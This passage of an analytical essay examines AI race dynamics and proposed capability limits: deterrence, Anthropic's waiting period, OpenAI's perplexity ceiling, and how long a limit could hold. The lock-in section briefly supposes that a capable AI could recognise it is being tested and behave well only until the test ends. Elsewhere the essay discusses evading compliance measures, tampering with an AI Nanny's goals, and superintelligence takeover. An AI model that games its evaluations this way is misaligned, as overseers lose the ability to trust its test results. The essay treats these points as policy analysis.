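In the model, the teams play once and can't talk, inspect one another or sign an agreement. Safety precautions always slow them down, although in practice some of the limits researchers have tried made systems more useful. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and a disaster is always total. Because of these simplifications, the model helps explain why competition might lead teams to neglect safety, but we can't use its percentages as forecasts.

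The behaviour of AI companies fits it only partly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work on their top models later that year, while close rivals continued theirs. The delays lasted weeks or months, so they don't show that a company would accept a disadvantage that compounded for years.

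### Limits that states could enforce

If every rival accepts the same constraint, none of them falls behind by obeying it. An enforceable agreement could therefore give rivals in a multipolar world some of the freedom a singleton has to accept constraints. Under the main proposals, states would enforce the agreement by cooperating, by threatening one another, or by handing the task to a machine.

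The physicist Anthony Aguirre favours closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes barring systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Developers could still build "Tool AI" with one or two of these features, such as AlphaGo, which is narrow, or a general system that answers questions but doesn't act by itself. They could also connect several tools into a larger system that people could monitor. Limits on computing power would help keep developers from reaching superintelligence, and security mechanisms built into chips would help governments control who used that power.

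Aguirre thinks we might lose "surprisingly little" by building AI tools instead of AGI, because scientists with good tools could still make rapid progress. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer. But if AGI turned out to offer something that tools couldn't, people could build it later, once they knew how to do so safely.

A fixed limit on computing power would weaken as algorithms improved. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could do under the same limit what would have taken 243 times as much computing power at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research on algorithms too.

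*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead. It argues that states can already stop a rival's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging it. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and go as far as bombing data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

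In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from a similar threat but treat it as a reason not to race. They examine the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. The rival might consider an attack limited to data centres and chip factories less dangerous than letting the project succeed.

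A country that avoided war would still have to control a system strong enough to defeat a superpower, and a race would leave it little time to learn how. If it did control the system, whoever ran it would have enough power at home to threaten democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each state most prefers that all hold back, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to race while the others held back.

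Here is an illustration with made-up values. Each cell shows what the outcome is worth to your country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **You race** | 3 | 2 |

Holding back is the better choice if the chance that your rival will do the same is above 50 percent. Inspections can therefore change your decision by making you more confident that your rival will hold back. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever your rival did, and inspections would make no difference. The argument depends on whether leaders believe that the winner of a race would also suffer. A government that was sure it could control its system might not believe this.

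Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This now looks doubtful because the companies closest to automating AI research sell their models to the public and use much the same chips and methods for commercial products and for research on more powerful systems.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more centralised solution in a 2012 paper on a "global AI Nanny". The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control many robots. It would prevent anyone from building technology that threatened its mission, help to end disease and scarcity, and avoid actions that most people would oppose. It would be strongly inclined against changing its goals or rapidly making itself more intelligent. It would have to hand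 over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The Nanny would be a deliberately limited singleton, so once it was in charge, its limits would only cause delay. But those limits mean it could gain that position only with a large lead over its competitors or the agreement of the major powers. It would also have to be intelligent enough to detect every secret project but not so intelligent that people couldn't trust it.

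| Proposal | Who measures | Who enforces | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed gates and compute limits | Regulators, with help from security features on chips | Governments, through laws and treaties | Use more efficient algorithms or hidden chips, or turn permitted tools into an agent |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival states' intelligence services | The same rivals, through cyberattacks or military strikes | Hide, scatter or protect data centres, or make the decisive advance in software |
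| Mutual restraint between states | Inspectors under an agreement | The states that signed it | Disguise a superintelligence project as a commercial one |
| AI Nanny | The Nanny's surveillance network | The Nanny and its robots | Tamper with its goals, or hide a project from it |

States can begin deterrence without a treaty, but they would have to attack before a rival gained a decisive advantage, and nobody may know how close the rival is. They might wait until the threat is useless, or attack too early and start a war over a harmless project. A treaty with good inspections would reduce both dangers, so the threat of sabotage is more useful as a backup to an agreement than as a replacement for one.

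### Anthropic's waiting period

In late 2026, AI companies began proposing limits of their own. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

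On November 30, Amodei's second essay outlined possible legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or even internal use. He also proposed a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could make the wait much longer.

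Anthropic adopted a smaller version as an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei considers this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

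Forecasters expect these measures to have modest effects. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
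|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
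| 60-day wait | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he says the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The six-week delay has little effect because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

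Amodei suggested in his first essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At Gould and Bostock's rate of 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

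Even a modest delay could be a serious competitive disadvantage. If American companies waited 60 days and Chinese companies didn't, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about this. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires a deal with China. He would pause research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

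For now, Anthropic decides when its waiting period starts and enforces it. The evaluators inside the company could help check, and under the proposed law, a government agency could take over. A company could evade the rule by describing training as unfinished, or by releasing a series of slightly improved models, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, so a weaker rule would achieve less.

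### Perplexity as a yardstick

In an essay on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

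Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Since lower perplexity is better, a perplexity limit would be a minimum score. Pachocki repeated the idea in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on December 7, saying "We must establish a stopping point".

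Perplexity has some advantages as a yardstick. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, and it has fallen as models have become more capable. OpenAI's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems when it had fallen to about 0.76. A perplexity figure is also harder to dispute than a written case that a model is safe.

In his reply on December 4, Kaplan welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw several problems with using it as a limit. One was that each company measures loss on its own code, so one company's 0.76 isn't comparable with another's. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this is easy to fix because a third party could create a shared set of test data.

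Improvements that come after pretraining are harder to deal with. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Kaplan used. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a later model, o3, scores 149 with about the same loss as GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the gain. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

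In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52 percent as fast as it has for the best such models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result applies to the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, or between 16 and 34 months across that interval.

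Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could cause, and isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies. Companies under a limit would probably move people and computing power into reinforcement learning, which would speed it up. But reinforcement learning might run out of easy gains without better pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues think that current pretrained models may already be good enough to reach an AI that fully automates AI research.

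Companies could also manipulate the measured loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but a company could make a subtler change. Suppose the minimum allowed loss is 0.76 and a model's real loss is 0.70. If the company made the model assign a probability about 400 times lower to one piece of text in every hundred, the measured loss would rise by about 0.01 × ln(400), or 0.06, and the model would appear to comply.

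To catch such tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see whether its score improved. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several words at once or to split text into pieces differently, and either change could affect the score.

A limit could become more tempting to break the longer it lasted, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms that nobody could use on the largest models. Algorithms are becoming three times as efficient each year, so the first company to break a two-year limit could get nine times as much out of the same chips. Spies could also steal the unused discoveries for a developer that had never agreed to the limit.

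Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that the stored-up progress does net harm only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and that regulators might lift the limit gradually or never. They would prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well.

### What outsiders can check

Outside evaluators would make each of these company proposals more credible, but companies have competitive reasons to withhold evaluators' findings from the public. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right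 to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company might sincerely want everyone to slow down and also profit if its rivals slowed down first. This is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, but it isn't an argument against having them.

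Some secrecy between rivals might be useful, because in the race model, teams that know more about capabilities take fewer precautions. Pachocki hesitated before publishing OpenAI's perplexity data because it would show competitors where the company stood, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Inspectors could reduce what rivals learn by seeing everything and publishing only whether a company had crossed a limit. However, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a yes or no could hide that the judgment was very close.

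## How a capability limit would narrow long-run outcomes

If the major powers agreed on a capability ceiling and enforced it, no superintelligence could take over the world or cure every disease while the ceiling held. But someone might still be able to lock in a set of values for millions of years, depending on how capable AI has to be to make that possible.

### Lock-in without superintelligence

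In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI roughly as capable as a person. They say superintelligence doesn't seem important to their arguments, and that AI well below human level in some areas, or the right combination of other technologies, might be enough for lock-in. If they are right, a capability limit anywhere above human level would leave lock-in possible.

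Most steps of the plan would not require superhuman AI. Ordinary computers can already store data and correct errors in it. People already interpret constitutions, command soldiers and produce energy, so human-level AI could do these jobs too. Monitoring a population may take even less ability, since a weak system could flag suspicious behaviour for a better one to check. An institution would need superhuman AI mainly to defend itself against someone else's superhuman AI, and a capability limit that everyone obeyed would remove that threat.

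Some of the proposed limits would therefore do little to rule out lock-in. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and any such limit is above the level that lock-in requires. Aguirre's plan to allow AI tools but not AGI would come closer to ruling it out, because a government with only AI tools would still need people as soldiers and officials, and those people could refuse orders.

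A capability limit could even make lock-in easier. An AI system that is more capable than its testers might realize it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. If an institution never improved its AI, its testers would always be about as capable as the systems they tested. Human-level systems are also probably easier to align than superintelligent ones. A limit would therefore make a misaligned AI less likely to lock in its own values, but it might make it easier for people to lock in theirs.

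A capability limit that slowed technological and political change would leave lock-in possible but weaken the motives for it, so fewer people might try. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that very rapid AI progress would encourage lock-in. A small lead could grow until one country or alliance dominated the world, and dangerous new weapons and ideologies would give its leaders reasons to build surveillance systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that if AI sped up politics and technology enough, people could see a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Leaders might then have to make society much more stable just to live out their natural lives.

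### What each of the four worlds rules out

If AI systems were capped at about the level of the best human experts, many copies could still do a great deal of research, so they might make many of the same discoveries as an uncapped system, but later. The cap would permanently rule out only what requires a more capable mind. The table compares the four cases for as long as each one lasts.

| World | Very good outcomes out of reach | Very bad outcomes out of reach | What someone could still lock in |
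|---|---|---|---|
| Full-capability singleton | Fully independent societies that correct one another | War between major powers | One set of values, everywhere the singleton can reach |
| Full-capability multipolar world | Reliable global coordination, unless a treaty provides it | One ruler's tyranny over everyone | Borders, treaties, or values that the powers share |
| Hobbled singleton | Independent societies, and anything that takes superhuman ability | War between major powers, and takeover by a superintelligence | One set of values and the ceiling itself, at least on Earth |
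| Hobbled multipolar world | Reliable coordination without a treaty, and anything that takes superhuman ability | One ruler's tyranny, and takeover by a superintelligence | Borders, shared values, or treaties, including the ceiling |

A full-capability singleton has the widest range of outcomes. It could end disease and prevent every war, or it could impose bad values on everyone. Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. The result could also be more permanent than in the other cases. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will limit each civilisation to a few dozen nearby galaxies. An institution that ruled all the galaxies within its reach by then would never meet an outside rival again.

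A multipolar world with no capability limit could contain many kinds of good society at once, and one bad ruler couldn't ruin them all. It could also end in a war fought with weapons that human-level researchers would never have invented.

In a hobbled singleton, the ceiling on AI capability protects people from a superintelligence but not from their own government. A dictator with loyal human-level AI might rule the Earth for millions of years. The dictator would have an extra reason to keep the ceiling, because better AI might help an opponent.

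Imposing one set of values by force would be hardest in a multipolar world with limited AI capability, because no power could count on a sudden technological lead and none would rule the rest. But the powers could still fight a nuclear war, and those that put all their resources into growth could gradually displace the others.

A ban on learning would rule out more good outcomes than a ceiling, since it could stop moral as well as scientific progress. A narrow goal might rule out fewer. For example, a singleton whose only task was to stop anyone from using weapons of mass destruction could leave people free to change almost everything else.

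### Stability through stagnation

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think values are easiest to keep in a civilisation that stops changing, because its AI systems have little new to learn. But such a civilisation also stops improving its defences, and it may never leave Earth.

A civilisation under a capability limit could die out long before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters implies that a civilisation no better protected than ours would last about a million years on average, and human-made dangers could shorten this. If a limit kept the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending war at 0.1 percent, the average would be only 1,000 years. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that pauses in AI research make stagnation more likely, and that a future without advanced AI wouldn't be very safe.

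The deadline for leaving Earth is far enough away to allow a compromise. A civilisation that stood still for a million years would use up only a thousandth of a billion-year future, and settling a few nearby solar systems would be enough to outlive the Earth. A limit could permit research on asteroid defence, energy storage and spaceflight while banning other kinds. Its designers would have to include these exceptions from the start, because a system built to resist every change to its goals would also resist adding them later.

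Staying on Earth could still mean giving up most of the future. Ord writes in *The precipice* that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, but that humanity could have trillions of years and billions of worlds if it learned to settle space. A civilisation that stayed on Earth for 500 million years would have only one planet, and would last 0.05 percent as long as one that survived for a trillion years.

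However, if humans died out, our part of space might not stay empty. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. He puts the chance that aliens would settle the region if nobody on Earth did at around 50 percent. A stagnant government could last until the Earth was nearly uninhabitable, which would leave no time for another species to evolve and build a civilisation.

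### How long a limit would have to hold

Let p be the chance that a limit fails in a given year. If p never changes and the years are independent, the chance that the limit lasts t years is

(1 − p)^t.

If the limit has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 50 percent chance of failing within 690 years.

If 100 powers must each keep to the limit, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance that all of them keep to it for a year is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach reaches 50 percent in about 7 years.

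| Yearly chance that each power breaks the limit | Half-life with one power | Half-life with 100 powers, until the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 8 months |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 7 years |
| 0.001% | 69,000 years | 690 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | 69,000 years |

For a capability limit to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years under a single power, the yearly risk of failure must be no more than about one in ten million. With 100 powers, the risk from each must be no more than about one in a billion. Nobody could establish such low risks from experience alone, because a limit would have to last about 30 million years without failing to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its yearly risk was below one in ten million. People would have to rely on a good understanding of how the limit could fail.

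The yearly risk of the limit failing could also change. If the risk starts at 0.1 percent and falls by a hundredth of its value each year, the yearly risks add up to about 10 percent, and the limit has about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. If the risk instead doubles every decade, the limit's half-life is about 56 years, compared with 690 years at a constant 0.1 percent.

Under a ceiling on AI, the risk seems more likely to rise, at least at first, because chips and algorithms keep improving. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a pause might hold only until people could build dangerous systems on consumer hardware, when nobody could control them. Regulators could prevent this by restricting research on chips and algorithms too, but that would bring the world closer to complete stagnation.

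### When a breach can be contained

In a singleton, the consequences of breaching the capability limit depend on who breaches it. If a secret laboratory exceeds the limit, the singleton has far more resources and can shut it down, as long as it finds the laboratory in time. But if the singleton itself drops the limit, nobody else is strong enough to stop it.

In a multipolar world, the other powers might contain a breach. Suppose they stop a fraction c of breaches before any lasting harm. With n powers, the yearly chance of an uncontained breach is about

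np(1 − c).

A hundred powers must therefore contain 99 percent of breaches to be as safe as a single power for which every breach is fatal. If they contain only 90 percent and p is 0.1 percent, the half-life falls from about 690 years to about 69.

The other powers' chances of stopping an offender depend on how quickly it grows stronger. Suppose one of 100 equal powers breaks the limit and starts doubling its capability while the others stand still. It matches the other 99 combined after about 6.6 doublings. The others then have less than seven months to notice, agree on a response and act if each doubling takes a month, or more than six years if each takes a year. Even a successful attack might come too late if the offender had already published its methods or spies had stolen them, because other powers could then break the limit too.

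These figures change if the powers share a weakness. If all 100 used copies of the same enforcement system, a single flaw could free them all at once. If they always failed together, the half-life would return to 690 years, but no power would be left to contain the breach.

### Restraint or permanent stagnation

Some people in AI safety propose limiting the goals of AI systems rather than their intelligence. Developers would build only "restrained" systems, whose goals don't call for ever more resources. Finding a cure for cancer would be an acceptable goal, but maximising profit or spreading particular values across space would not.

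Supporters of restraint argue that a powerful system with an unlimited aim would push the world to extremes, where small differences in values matter a great deal. Two people who agree about almost everything today might each find the other's ideal universe worthless. If one set of values fills the future, it probably won't be yours, and you might doubt that yours deserve to. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to replace us with people more like themselves. Supporters of restraint would rather let values keep changing through culture and argument, even if technology advanced more slowly.

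But restraint is hard to define. One system could have the limited task of writing a plan to maximise profit, and another the limited task of carrying it out, but together they would pursue an unlimited aim. Restrained systems would also have to stop anyone who built an unrestrained one, which they would do only if their goals gave them enough reason to.

A permanent limit might also be a catastrophe in itself. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* lists permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In this scenario, humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that technology could allow. Ord's broader definition in *The Precipice* covers any risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Permanent stagnation could fit this definition even if everyone lived comfortably,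 but a dark age that eventually ended would not.

Ord could hold this view and still support some limits. The first chapter of *The precipice* opens with a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan about civilisations that survive because they "place limits on what may and what must not be done". Restraint need not cause stagnation, since restrained systems could still invent medicines and spacecraft.

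The main disagreement is over whether it would be bad if nobody ever used most of the resources in space. If a larger flourishing civilisation is better, this would be an enormous loss. It might be no loss to someone who cares only about how well existing people live, or who expects expansion to spread misery as well as happiness.

A permanent rule of restraint would also be a form of lock-in, because it would stop later generations from deciding, after careful thought, that some aim deserved unlimited resources. People could keep the power to repeal the rule, but a future dictator might then use that power.

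### How long a temporary limit should last

A temporary limit could give people time to make AI safer and to work out which values they want to last. How long they should wait depends largely on whose interests count.

If future generations count fully, even a long delay loses little value. A 1,000-year delay uses up a millionth of a billion-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a permanent catastrophe by more than about one in a million, provided that waiting created no other risks. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work made the same general case for very long delays. But waiting usually carries other risks. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of some other catastrophe adds up to a 63 percent chance over 1,000 years.

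Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately considers only people who are alive today, and for them delay is much more expensive. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately is better for life expectancy than never launching it when

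(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33 percent.

People can also wait for the risk to fall. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before a successful launch, m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate afterwards, and r the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

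(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The table shows how long they should wait, according to this formula.

| Initial risk that everyone dies | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 4 years | 20 months |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 5 years | 2 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if safety research makes little difference, and a short wait is enough if the research works very quickly. Bostrom thinks safety research would advance fastest just after AGI became available, when researchers could study the actual system. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

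Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The simple model does have the disturbing implication that a 4 percent chance of 1,400 more years, with a 96 percent chance that everyone dies, is better than a certain 40 years. Bostrom's later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life, which makes their results somewhat more cautious. Bostrom also says his results don't support any particular policy on their own.

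Capped AI might weaken the case for speed. Bostrom considers a medical advance that, within five years, would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent. During a 50-year wait, existing people would then face about five years at the current death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to 9.5 years at the current rate. Human-level AI might be able to develop such treatments, and people could then keep a ceiling for much longer with the same risk of dying while they wait.

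### When a temporary limit becomes permanent

Once a limit is in place, governments may never lift it. Bostrom compares them to someone who wants to swim but hesitates to enter cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, a government might decide to wait a little longer, even if nobody had changed their mind. Leaders who are never very old or very ill may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and so may their successors. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent endless delay, but that a single dominant power or a strong international body might keep postponing the launch.

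It is therefore hard to make a limit last long enough but not forever. A developer that uses its lead to pause can wait only until its competitors catch up. Current leads are a few months, which wouldn't give people enough time to settle which values should last. A strict worldwide ban could give them centuries, but it would stop development everywhere, so it is more likely to become permanent. The ban's enforcers might also have surveillance systems and human-level AI, which could be enough to lock in their own values before other people had finished deciding.

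The rules for ending a limit could greatly affect how long it lasts. Suppose ten powers review a ban every ten years, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of wanting to keep it. If the ban continues only when all ten agree, it has about a 60 percent chance of surviving each review and will probably end by the second review. If the powers can lift it only when all ten agree, the chance of lifting it at any review is about one in ten trillion. A ban meant to allow centuries of reflection would need a rule somewhere between these two. It would also have to leave people and AI systems free to reconsider their values, which a broad ban on learning would prevent.
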